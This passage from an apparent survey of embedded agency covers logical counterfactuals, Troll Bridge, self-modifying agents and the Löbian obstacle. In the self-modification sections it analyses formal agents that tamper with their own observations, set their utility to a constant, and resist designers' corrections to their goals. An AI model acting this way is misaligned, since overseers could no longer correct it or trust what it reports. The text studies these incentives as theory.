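If both lists start with 10, a proof that the agent won't take the ten would make it record a payoff of 10 for taking the ten, and then take it (the model breaks ties in favour of the ten). PA would then have proved something false, so if PA is sound, there is no such proof. Benson-Tilsen shows that putting the best possible payoff first for every action is the only ordering that guarantees the best choice whatever the true payoffs are.

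With probabilities, the value of the other action is undefined. An agent that is certain to take the five has $P(A=10)=0$, so

$$P(U=10 \mid A=10)=\frac{P(U=10 \text{ and } A=10)}{P(A=10)}=\frac{0}{0}.$$

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* points out that if the world is deterministic and the agent describes it accurately enough, every action the agent does not take has probability zero.

People seem to handle this problem well enough. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows they will take the ten and, when asked about taking the five, thinks "I'd have to be blind!" The thought is absurd but harmless, because taking the five still looks bad. The formal agent is stuck in the opposite case, where it takes the five, knows that it does, and has absurd beliefs about taking the ten.

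### Taking the action one has ruled out

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair called "playing chicken with the universe", or the *chicken rule*. The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately.

If PA is sound, the rule never fires, because firing would make PA prove a falsehood. But its presence in the program is enough to stop PA from proving that the agent leaves the ten on the table, so the empty conditionals about the ten never appear. Benson-Tilsen's ordering works the same way.

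Benson-Tilsen is not happy with the rule, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge and it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its source code would keep the clause. The second worry is serious for any program that rewrites itself. Because the clause never fires, a programmer tidying up the warehouse robot's program P might delete it as dead code, expecting to get candidate (b), a program with different code and the same behaviour. But if the shortened program reasons about its own new code, the spurious proofs can come back and change its behaviour.

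### Exploring at random

An agent that learns from experience can gather data on the ten by taking it now and then. Under *epsilon-exploration*, the agent takes each action with at least a small probability $\varepsilon$. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

Random exploration works if the agent faces the same two bills every day, but it is riskier elsewhere. A robot that makes 10,000 choices a day and explores on one in a thousand makes about ten random moves a day, and some of them may send it off the edge of a loading dock. Demski, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, notes that an exploring agent with a button that destroys the world would eventually press it.

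Exploration can also mislead an agent, because an action taken unpredictably can have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft may go well, since the interviewer could not have predicted it, but an applicant with a policy of stealing would not be hired.

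Copies make this worse. Suppose the two robots with the chore are both doing it, and each comes out a minute ahead. The chore is worthwhile because their choices are linked, but each robot randomizes separately, which breaks the link. When the first robot skips the chore at random, its twin still does it, so the first robot gains two minutes instead of one. It learns that skipping is better, its twin learns the same, and soon neither does the chore or gains anything.

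### Troll Bridge

Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons to doubt that an agent can avoid the problem by being less sure of its own action. Even an agent that knows its source code perfectly could allow for hardware failure, give every action some positive probability, and condition on that action. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the spurious proof within that 95%. Second, a conditional probability can be well defined but useless. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is probably insane, so going right looks terrible. If the agent goes left only for this reason, its choice isn't based on anything it has learned about the path itself.

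Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, turns this worry into a theorem. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and wading through the stream is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", in which case the agent gets −10.

The agent assigns probability 1 to whatever its logic proves and 0 to whatever its logic refutes. It follows a probabilistic chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns probability 0 to crossing and stay if it assigns probability 0 to staying. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if the two are tied. The chicken rule counts as a dumb reason to cross. Let $B$ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

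1. Suppose the agent's logic proves $B$, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. It did not cross for the expected utility. Given a proof of $B$, crossing is worth −10 (if it has a defined value at all) and the stream is worth 0.
3. So the chicken rule must have fired.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if the logic proves $B$, then $B$ is true. The agent's logic can follow this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves $B$.

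The agent becomes certain that crossing would be a disaster, so it stays off the bridge. Demski points out that it would still refuse to cross if the penalty for the explosion were 0.000001 instead of 10, however confident it was in its own logic.

A reader of the post objected that the agent's reasoning sounds sane. If the agent acts only on proofs, crossing would mean that it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so it should not cross. Demski accepts that such an agent has good reason not to cross. But the objection seems to fail for a probabilistic agent, which should be able to take a small risk for a large gain. Demski compares the mistake to one in chess. A player who rejects a move because only a bad player would make it, before working out where the move leads, may have no reason to avoid the move except that they already avoid it.

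Exploration does not help, because the troll can treat a random crossing as a dumb reason too. Demski sees the chicken rule and exploration as two ends of one scale. An agent can take an action when it has proved that it won't, when the action's probability is zero or below $\varepsilon$, or at random. According to the post, an exploring agent that uses logical induction (a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements) might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 per crossing, and then find the proof and never cross again. An agent that learns from rewards without logic is less vulnerable. If it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, it crosses and keeps crossing.

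The designer of a logical agent needs something like the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, but an agent with that rule can reason itself into refusing to cross a safe bridge.

### What a theory of logical counterfactuals would have to supply

The agent needs to accept "if my program returned 10, I would get ten dollars" and reject "if my program returned 10, I would get nothing", even when it can prove that its program returns 5. The "if" part of both sentences is then logically impossible. Philosophers call such conditionals *counterpossibles*, and a theory of *logical counterfactuals* would specify which of them to accept. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argued that embedded agents need such a theory and tried to build one from graphical models and from proof search. On the standard philosophical account, due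 to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a conditional is true if its "then" part holds in the nearest possible worlds where its "if" part is true. When there are no such worlds, the account counts the conditional as true, so the agent still could not reject the claim that returning 10 would get it nothing.

The problem looks easy from outside, where one can replace A with a program that returns 10 and see what U returns. Demski and Garrabrant reply that anyone who does this has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of the work of solving the problem. An agent inside the world can't observe where that boundary is.

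Benson-Tilsen considers letting the agent make the same swap in its own reasoning. This would give the right values in a universe that responds only to the agent's action. Benson-Tilsen sets the idea aside because the goal is an agent that can recognise its own copies by logical deduction, and reasoning with the swap fails to account for them. Suppose P has to choose between the north and south aisles, and candidate (a), P on a second machine, faces the same choice with the same history. If P imagines a different program in its own body that returns "north", the second machine's choice doesn't change. If P supposes that P itself returns "north", both machines go north, and so does candidate (b) if P can prove that (b) behaves identically to P. The choice made by candidate (e), the strangers' program, need not change in either case.

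A theory would therefore have to specify what else changes when an agent supposes that its own output is different. The outputs of exact copies should change with it, but the consistency of arithmetic should not, although the agent on the bridge reasons as though crossing could change it. For programs that merely resemble P, such as the better planner in candidate (c), Demski and Garrabrant suggest that control should fall off quickly as the logical correlation weakens, but they have no rule for how.

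One proposal was to trust a short proof that an action leads to some outcome if any proof that the agent won't take the action is much longer. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a counterexample in which one action yields 5 and the other yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. This is Troll Bridge without the troll, and Demski writes that Troll Bridge was invented to counter this kind of proposal.

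### Progress since 2018

Demski and Garrabrant's survey, first published in 2018, listed logical counterfactuals as an open problem. In 2021 Demski thought the problem was mostly settled in outline. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should match its conditional ones, because otherwise a bookmaker can offer it bets on which it is sure to lose. But an agent that calculates its counterfactuals from conditional probabilities fails at Troll Bridge.

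Demski proposes letting the conditional and counterfactual expectations agree in practice without deriving one from the other. If the agent has proved that crossing is worth −10, its conditional expectation has to follow the proof, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at +10. The agent then crosses because crossing looks good, and the troll leaves the bridge standing. A proof of $B$ would no longer make $B$ true, so Löb's theorem no longer applies. The idea is attractive, but it needs some principle that makes the two kinds of expectation agree in real situations and leaves them free to differ in hypothetical ones. Demski had not constructed a theory that does this.

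Philosophers have more to offer on counterpossibles than the early work on embedded agents assumed. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that an agent needs them only if it is certain which algorithm it runs. Otherwise "my algorithm returns 10" is an ordinary possibility, since the agent might be running a different algorithm. Few people are that certain, but a program with access to its own source code could be. For those cases Kocurek lists several existing accounts, some using impossible worlds and others using causal models that include mathematical facts. Kocurek favours treating a counterpossible as a shift in what the agent's words mean, which keeps the probabilities coherent. Which shifts are reasonable remains an open question, and a robot would need the answer. Logicians are still proposing new systems, including one in *Stratified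 Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the most complete result. It avoids the question of what reward an untaken option would have brought by defining an agent that never assigns a reward to such an option. The agent faces a long series of decisions and draws on many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The hypotheses bid for each decision in an auction. The winner pays the reward it promised and collects the reward its recommendation actually brings. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, and a small allowance keeps those with little money from being excluded permanently.

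If the two bills are scaled to rewards of 0.5 and 1, the hypothesis "take the five and expect 0.9" loses 0.4 each time it wins the auction, so it soon runs out of money. "Take the five and expect 0.5" is accurate, but "take the ten and expect 1" is also accurate and can outbid it. One of the paper's theorems implies that the agent takes the ten in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The claim that the ten pays nothing never enters the auction, because a hypothesis estimates the reward only for the option it recommends.

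The method also handles a choice that no all-knowing agent could. One option pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both values would always prefer the option it was not about to take. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to take the 1/2.

These guarantees hold only in the long run, over many decisions. The agent aims for the highest reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds, and it can test an option only by taking it. That is a poor fit for a robot deciding whether to overwrite its own program, since most of the benefit or harm would come later, and the program that was supposed to learn from the test might no longer exist.

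## Learning agents that can rewrite their policy or their utility function

If testing a new program could destroy a robot, the robot has to evaluate the program before installing it. AIXI cannot do this, because its planning formula assumes that AIXI itself will make every later choice. Researchers have extended the formula to agents whose actions can change the policy that chooses their later actions. Whether such an agent keeps its goal depends mostly on which policy it expects to follow in the future and which utility function it uses to score the results.

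### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, consider an agent much like AIXI that can modify its own code, in an environment that can read that code. Rewards can then depend on the agent's program as well as its actions. This allows the environment to make an offer they call the *Simpleton Gambit*. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, the agent gets a larger reward than it could obtain in any other way if it modifies itself so that it can never again do anything except some default action. In the warehouse, a device beside the dock might give the robot one point a minute for as long as its memory chip contains a program that only makes it stand still.

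Orseau and Ring used the gambit to compare reward-seeking, goal-seeking, predictive and knowledge-seeking agents. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* defines the four by their utility functions and the weight they give to future steps. All of them maximise utility, so any of them would accept a good enough offer, though the definitions imply that what counts as good enough differs between them.

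The reward-seeking agent adds up its rewards, each between 0 and 1, over a fixed number of future steps. If the robot expects 0.6 points a minute from delivering parcels over the next 100 minutes, it should accept the device's offer, because standing still would earn it 100 points instead of 60. It should refuse if the offer is a single reward of one point. The goal-seeking agent gets one point when it reaches its goal, which can happen only once, and the point's value halves with each step of delay. It has no use for its program after reaching the goal, so it should accept whenever the gambit gets it there sooner.

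The predictive agent gets a point each time a fixed method of prediction, such as Solomonoff's, correctly predicts its next observation. Because the method is part of the utility function, the agent keeps earning points after it has become a simpleton, so it has good reason to accept an offer that leaves it standing still in front of a blank wall. The knowledge-seeking agent seeks observations that rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It has the most reason to refuse, because a program that repeats one action cannot run experiments. It should accept only if the offer includes information that it could not have found for itself.

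An agent that wrongly believes it is facing the gambit does very badly because it gives up all its future actions and gets little in return, as noted on LessWrong.

### Tampering with observations

An agent can also raise its score by changing what it observes. Ring and Orseau model this with a *delusion box*, a part of the environment that lets the agent rewrite its observations before they arrive. The reward-seeking agent can set the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will do so, at the latest, once it believes the box exists with probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box. For the robot earning 0.6 a minute, this threshold is about 71%. The goal-seeking and predictive agents use the box too. The knowledge-seeking agent does not use it consistently, because it learns nothing from observations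 it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can write to the agent's code as well as read it. In one special case, the code can only be the agent's own program or a simpleton program that sets the box to show a reward of 0. The agent can give itself the maximum reward as long as its program is intact, so it loses reward only if its program is replaced. The optimal reward-seeking agent therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged. In this position, the warehouse robot would care about parcels only insofar as they affected whether its program survived.

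In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed removing an agent's incentive to tamper with its observations by defining utility over its learned model of the world instead. In one example, a signal keeps its value for four steps and is then reset at random, and the agent earns a point whenever its last action matches the signal. If the agent watches the signal, it can be certain of a match on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it loses track of the signal and averages 0.5, so it leaves them alone. This result depends on the random resets, because in a deterministic world an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe the signal.

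This works only while the agent keeps that utility function, so Hibbard asked whether an agent that can modify itself would replace it.

### Hibbard's proposition

Hibbard's self-modifying policy $\pi$ takes a history $h$ and returns both an action $a'$ and the policy $\pi'$ that the agent will use next. Its value is

$$v(\pi,h)=u(h)+\gamma\,v(\pi',ha'),\qquad v(\pi,ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v(\pi,hao).$$

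Here $\rho$ is the agent's belief about the next observation $o$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The agent uses its present utility function $u$ to score every step, including those after a change. The agent $\pi^*$ always picks the action and next policy with the highest value, and it changes policy only if the new one has a strictly higher value.

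Hibbard proves that $\pi^*$ never changes its policy. If switching to $\pi'$ after some history were a strict improvement, $\pi'$ would have to do better than $\pi^*$ after some next observation. But after that observation, $\pi^*$ picks the best of all pairs of action and policy, including the pair $\pi'$ would pick, so $\pi'$ cannot do better. The proof also covers changes to the utility function or discount factor, because these would make a difference only by changing the agent's later choices.

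The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that an intelligent system will protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its later versions share them. Hibbard's proposition is a formal version of this argument. The agent it describes can still learn, because following its policy already includes updating on past observations to improve its predictions.

The proposition assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, which excludes the Simpleton Gambit and many ordinary interactions with others. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an agent whose utility function others can partly observe may want to change it in order to cooperate, bargain, make promises and threats, or resist blackmail.

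An agent that judges every change by its present utility function can still have a good reason to replace that function. For example, suppose a warehouse robot's utility function counts only parcels delivered, and a forklift helps only robots whose code penalizes blocking its path. The robot delivers 60 parcels an hour alone. With the forklift's help it could deliver 80, minus 5 for the detours needed to keep the path clear, or 75 in total. By its present utility function, the robot should therefore adopt one that also penalizes blocking the forklift.

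### Three ways to value a change

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* defines two models of self-modification. In the first, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and a choice of the policy that will select its next action. The agent picks that policy by name, for instance by giving a program that computes it. Some policies have no name, since there are always more policies than actions. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A robot that finds a faster route and starts using it is still following the same rule for choosing actions from its history.

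In the second model, the agent chooses its next utility function and then follows the policy that is best under that function. The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent enter a command that makes its utility function always equal 1. The command gives it a perfect score without the good chess moves its designers wanted.

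Whether the agent enters the command depends on how it calculates value. Let $h_k$ be the history before step $k$, and $h_{k+1}$ the history after the agent has taken action $a_k$ and received a percept. $Q$ is the expected value of an action, and $V$ is the value of following the policy in the superscript from a given history. An agent calculating value at time $t$ could use any of three rules.

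The *hedonistic* value function scores each step with the utility function that the agent will have after that step:

$$Q^{\text{he},\pi}(h_k a_k)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_{k+1}(h_{k+1})+\gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h_{k+1})\bigr].$$

The *ignorant* value function uses the present utility function, $u_t$, but assumes that the present policy will go on choosing the actions:

$$Q_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h_k a_k)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_t(h_{k+1})+\gamma V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h_{k+1})\bigr].$$

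The *realistic* value function also uses the present utility function, but it predicts later actions from $\pi_{k+1}$, the policy that the action puts in place:

$$Q_t^{\text{re}}(h_k a_k)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_t(h_{k+1})+\gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{k+1}}(h_{k+1})\bigr].$$

The paper proves a theorem about each. A hedonistic agent does best by switching to a utility function that always returns 1. It then gets $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots=1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible total, whatever it does in the world. The hedonistic formula also predicts later actions from the old policy, but a version that predicts them correctly has the same flaw. In the worst case, the agent ends up caring only about staying switched on.

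An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. If two policies act identically in the world and differ only in which successor they install, the ignorant value function gives them the same value. The agent therefore has no reason either to damage itself or to avoid doing so. The paper notes that designers who think of agents dualistically will typically build this kind, since they never consider that an action could affect the agent.

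For a realistic agent, the theorem is reassuring. If its first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by the realistic value function, every later policy $\pi_t$ that it comes to use acts just as well by the original standard:

$$Q_1^{\text{re}}\bigl(h_t\,\pi_t(h_t)\bigr)=Q_1^{\text{re}}\bigl(h_t\,\pi_1(h_t)\bigr).$$

The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent's current policy is optimal, and the agent considers installing a successor that would act badly after some percept. The agent assigns every percept a positive probability, so installing that successor has a lower expected value than keeping $\pi_1$. An optimal action therefore cannot install it, so the next policy is also optimal.

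This improves on Hibbard's proposition, which relies on the agent not modifying itself when two options are tied. The realistic agent can break ties in any way and will still make only harmless changes. The guarantee covers only histories that the agent can reach, so a successor might behave terribly in situations that never arise.

### A two-step example

The warehouse robot has two hours left to work. Its utility for each hour is the share of parcels that it delivers on time, and $\gamma=0.9$. An intact robot will deliver 0.7 of the parcels in the second hour. In the first hour, it has three options:

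- It can use the main aisle, deliver 0.6 and keep its program.
- It can take a shortcut past a strong magnet and deliver 0.8. The magnet will wipe part of its chip, so it will stand still in the second hour.
- It can spend the hour at a terminal, deliver nothing and set its utility function to 1. Every action will then be equally good by its own standard, and let's assume that it stands still. The terminal is closed in the second hour.

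| First-hour option | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 0.6 + 0.63 = 1.23 | 0.6 + 0.63 = 1.23 | 0.6 + 0.63 = 1.23 |
| Past the magnet | 0.8 + 0.63 = 1.43 | 0.8 + 0.63 = 1.43 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.80 |
| Terminal | 1 + 0.9 = 1.90 | 0 + 0.63 = 0.63 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The hedonistic robot goes to the terminal, the ignorant robot drives past the magnet and the realistic robot takes the main aisle. They achieve 0, 0.80 and 1.23 respectively under the original utility function. The ignorant robot sees no benefit in the terminal because it scores the first hour by parcels. Its mistake at the magnet is to expect 0.7 of the second hour's parcels to reach the dock, although the program that would deliver them will be gone.

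Suppose that an intact robot could deliver only 0.1 in the second hour. For the realistic robot, the main aisle is then worth 0.6 + 0.09 = 0.69, while the shortcut past the magnet is still worth 0.80, so it takes the shortcut and lets the magnet wipe its chip. This is a small Simpleton Gambit, and the robot is right to accept it by its own standard. This choice doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the agent can combine any action in the world with any modification, including none. A robot with that freedom would take the shortcut and keep its program.

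### What the theorem allows

A realistic agent with an optimal policy will accept any successor that acts optimally by the agent's present utility function. If P is such an agent, it can install candidate (b), the rewritten version with the same behaviour, or candidate (e), the strangers' program, provided (e) is also optimal. The value function doesn't depend on who wrote the successor or how much code it shares with P. P will reject (f), the version with the flipped sign. A hedonistic P might well prefer (f), because delivering every parcel late is easier than delivering every parcel on time.

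Candidate (c), the better planner, cannot exist in this model because nothing plans better than an optimal policy. The model also excludes (a) and (d). It contains only one agent at a time, so P cannot start a second machine. It also gives each new policy the true history, so no successor starts with false memories.

A realistic agent tries to preserve its utility function, which can cause trouble for its designers. If they want to correct a mistake in the function, the agent will resist. If they intended the function to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent may prefer to stop that learning and keep its original function. The paper adds that the agent may also remove its own random exploration, which is meant to keep it from getting stuck with a wrong belief, because exploring usually lowers the reward it expects.

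The theorem covers changes to the agent, but not changes to its observations. A realistic chess player whose utility is its reward won't set its utility function to 1, but it may reprogram the chessboard to send a reward of 1 after every move, which is the delusion box problem again.

### Dropping perfect rationality

The theorem requires the first policy to be exactly optimal, so it fails for agents with bounded rationality. Self-modification can make such an agent's performance deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that starts with the right goal can gradually drift away from it.

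A robot that accepts any option whose value is within 0.1 of the best available shows how this can happen. Suppose its utility is at most 1 per step and its discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$, so its discounted total is at most 10. If the robot cannot modify itself, it chooses afresh at every step and loses at most 0.1 each time. Its total discounted loss from any point in time is therefore at most $0.1/(1-0.9)=1$.

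If the robot can modify itself, it might install a successor that works perfectly for 44 steps and then does nothing forever. When the robot makes this choice, it reduces the discounted value by at most $10\times 0.9^{44}\approx 0.097$, which is within its tolerance. Forty-four steps later, it loses all the remaining reward. In general, a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ that the agent accepts now can be as large as $\varepsilon/\gamma^n$ when it arrives $n$ steps later, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A robot that kept its program could choose again at that point, but this one has left the choice to its successor.

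The robot's goal can drift in a similar way. The robot might accept a successor with a slightly different utility function because it expects the difference to do little harm. That successor chooses the next one by its own standard, and each change can seem small to the version that makes it.

Wrong beliefs seem less dangerous, at least within the model. The proof for realistic agents requires the belief to give every percept a nonzero probability, but the belief need not be true. A perfectly rational robot that wrongly thinks the north aisle is faster will install successors that make the same choices it would have made on the same evidence, so self-modification doesn't make the mistake worse.

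Beliefs about self-modification are an exception, because the model assumes that the agent knows exactly which policy or utility function each action will install. If the robot in the two-step example had thought the magnet was harmless, it would still have driven past it, even using the right formula. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* lists learning about the effects of self-modification as an important next step.

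Limited computing power makes the effects of self-modification hard to learn. An agent cannot, for instance, compute in advance what a successor with greater resources would do. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* proposes agents that learn models of their own calculations of future value. Such an agent could predict the results of its calculations from experience, much as it predicts the weather. That looks more realistic than assuming it already knows the results, but the guarantee for perfectly rational agents does not carry over to it.

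### Space-time embedded intelligence

Every agent discussed so far has some part outside the world. Its policy may change, but something external runs its current policy, and its actions are separate from its percepts. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the separation between agent and world in two stages.

A *space-embedded* agent's code and memory are part of its environment. At each step, the current policy outputs a candidate for the next policy, and the environment returns the one the agent will have. The returned policy might be the candidate, a damaged version of it, or an upgrade from an engineer. Such an agent can in principle predict that people will change its code, whereas AIXI cannot.

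No reward-seeking agent whose code is part of its environment can do as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment. For any program, some environment always gives that program a reward of 0 and every other program a reward of 1. If P's warehouse were such an environment, P could maximize its rewards by becoming a different program.

A space-embedded agent still runs on an external device with unlimited speed. In a *space-time-embedded* agent, the environment performs the computation as well. Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the world as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The agent is the contents of one tape, which the machine uses like any other part of its memory. Let $\pi_t$ be those contents at step $t$. Their value is

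$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid \pi_{<t})\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr],$$

where $\rho$ gives the probability of the next contents and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value among those no longer than a fixed number of bits. Without the limit, the best program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the start, and the program can grow afterwards.

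Unlike AIXI's planning, this involves only one "max", over the initial program. Everything later is a prediction about what the world will do with that program's bits. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers who write $\pi_1$ make a genuine choice, and the programmers are part of the environment too.

The formula can assign a value to $\pi_1$ without identifying any later part of the world as the same agent. Orseau and Ring describe $\pi_t$ after the first steps as a window onto whatever part of the environment the utility function uses, which can be the whole environment. The utility function scores what happens in the window, so it need not appear anywhere in the program.

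Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The initial agent is a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and utility is 1 at every step at which the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come from outside and destroy it. If step $t$ has weight $1/2^t$, an initial pattern that gives the heart a 90% chance of surviving each step has a value of about 0.41, and one that gives it a 50% chance has a value of about 0.17. This calculation is the same even if the heart drifts far from the original square and the other cells no longer resemble the original agent.

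The choice of utility function therefore settles much of what one might expect a theory of identity to settle. For example, if utility requires the chip to contain P's exact code, then (b) is worth nothing, even though it behaves just like P. Orseau and Ring ask which part of the whole computation defines who the agent is. They suggest the initial program, the utility function or the time weights as possibilities, but leave the question open.

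An embedded agent changes its world just by calculating what its actions would do, so a complete calculation would have to include itself. Orseau and Ring also avoid this problem of self-reference by valuing every initial program from outside and selecting the best one. Whether that program reasons about itself depends on what works in its world.

Wyeth and Hutter think this framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. The criticism seems fair. We can use the formula to rank initial programs only if we already know what would happen to each of them in the world, and it doesn't show how a good program would learn, plan or judge a proposed successor. Orseau and Ring themselves acknowledge that we know far too little about $\rho$, the universe we live in, and that hiding the exchange of actions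 and observations makes it harder to reason about what an agent does.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, use a similar model but put the agent's own reasoning back into it. Their agents approve a self-modification only if they can find a suitable proof about it. The proof rules must be strong enough for the agent to approve obviously good changes, but rules that are too powerful lead to inconsistency, and the agent may then approve obviously bad ones.

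## Agents that must prove their successors safe, and the Löbian obstacle

The proof requirement that Fallenstein and Soares impose on their agents is very cautious, which suits a robot that might not survive a bad rewrite. But an agent that follows it has trouble approving a successor that also follows it, even an exact copy. The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem: a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

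### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the first complete design for an agent of this kind. A Gödel machine is a program with two parts. One part interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for ways to rewrite the whole program, including itself. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the known facts about the environment and the utility function, which can penalize computing time. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, because a program can print its own code.

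The searcher generates pairs, each made up of a piece of rewriting code called *switchprog* and a candidate proof. It runs switchprog once it has proved the *target theorem*,

$$u(\text{run switchprog at time } t) > u(\text{keep the present program at time } t),$$

where $u$ is the expected utility from then on.

A machine that keeps its present program goes on searching, so the right-hand side of this rule already includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. If waiting were better, the inequality would be false. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms, its utility function and its initial search method. The theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but it seems to need more, because a consistent system can still prove false statements, and the machine would act on them.

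The machine can prove the inequality without calculating either side. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the moment it takes to install the new code. But the machine has to ignore any change it cannot prove to be an improvement, however good the change is. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. This reply seems hasty, since people often adopt improvements based on tests, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a later coding agent, does too.

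Schmidhuber also points out that a proof of the target theorem covers all the further rewrites that a rewrite leads to, so a single proof covers every "meta-level". This is true, but it makes the proof harder to find. If the new program will rewrite itself based on its own proofs, the machine has to show that acting on those proofs will turn out well before anyone has found them. It may be able to avoid having to show this for the faster subroutine, because the old and new programs would find the same proofs and any unsoundness would affect both sides of the inequality, but not if the new program would do things that the old one would not.

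### Approving a successor without foreseeing its actions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, studied this problem for a simpler agent. The agent has a goal $G$, which is either achieved or not, and it reasons in a formal theory $T$, such as Peano arithmetic (PA) together with a description of the world. It takes an action only if $T$ proves that the action achieves $G$. Building a successor is an action, so the agent builds one only if $T$ proves that doing so achieves $G$.

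According to MIRI's summary of a 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares, an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. This is the *Vingean principle*, named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. An agent therefore can't prove a smarter successor safe by working out everything the successor will do, and has to approve it for general reasons instead.

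The reference article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to think that it would try to win and reason effectively. In the formal theory, the parent may therefore refer to its successor's actions only in general statements, such as "every action it takes achieves $G$". Similarly, an agent deciding whether to think for another minute can't know what it will think, but it needs to expect that its thoughts will serve its goal.

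Standard expected-utility theory violates this principle. AIXI's planning formula, for instance, specifies every later decision in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used formal proof because a proof can cover every action without listing them.

### Deriving the obstacle

Suppose the warehouse robot P is deciding whether to switch on candidate (c), which has the same goal and a better planner. Both reason in $T$ and act only on proofs. Let $S(b)$ be the sentence "if (c) takes action $b$, then $G$ is achieved", and let $\Box$ mean "$T$ proves".

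1. P may switch on (c) only if $T$ proves that doing so achieves $G$. Assume $T$ already proves that (c), once on, will take some action.
2. P reads (c)'s code and sees that (c) acts only on proofs. So $T$ proves that for every action $b$, if (c) takes $b$, then $\Box S(b)$.
3. P needs a proof that for every action $b$, if (c) takes $b$, then $G$ is achieved.
4. To get from step 2 to step 3, P needs $\Box S(b) \to S(b)$ for every action $b$. In words, if $T$ proves that an action of (c)'s would achieve the goal, then it would.
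5. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves $\Box S(b) \to S(b)$ only if it already proves $S(b)$.
6. P would therefore have to prove $S(b)$ itself for every action open to (c) before switching (c) on.

Step 6 requires P to do the work it wanted to delegate. If P can't settle whether one of (c)'s possible actions is safe, it can't approve (c) in this way, even though (c) would check that action before taking it. The designers can't solve this by adding "whatever $T$ proves is true" to $T$ as an axiom that also covers the enlarged theory's own proofs, because the enlarged theory would then prove its own soundness and, by Löb's theorem, every other statement.

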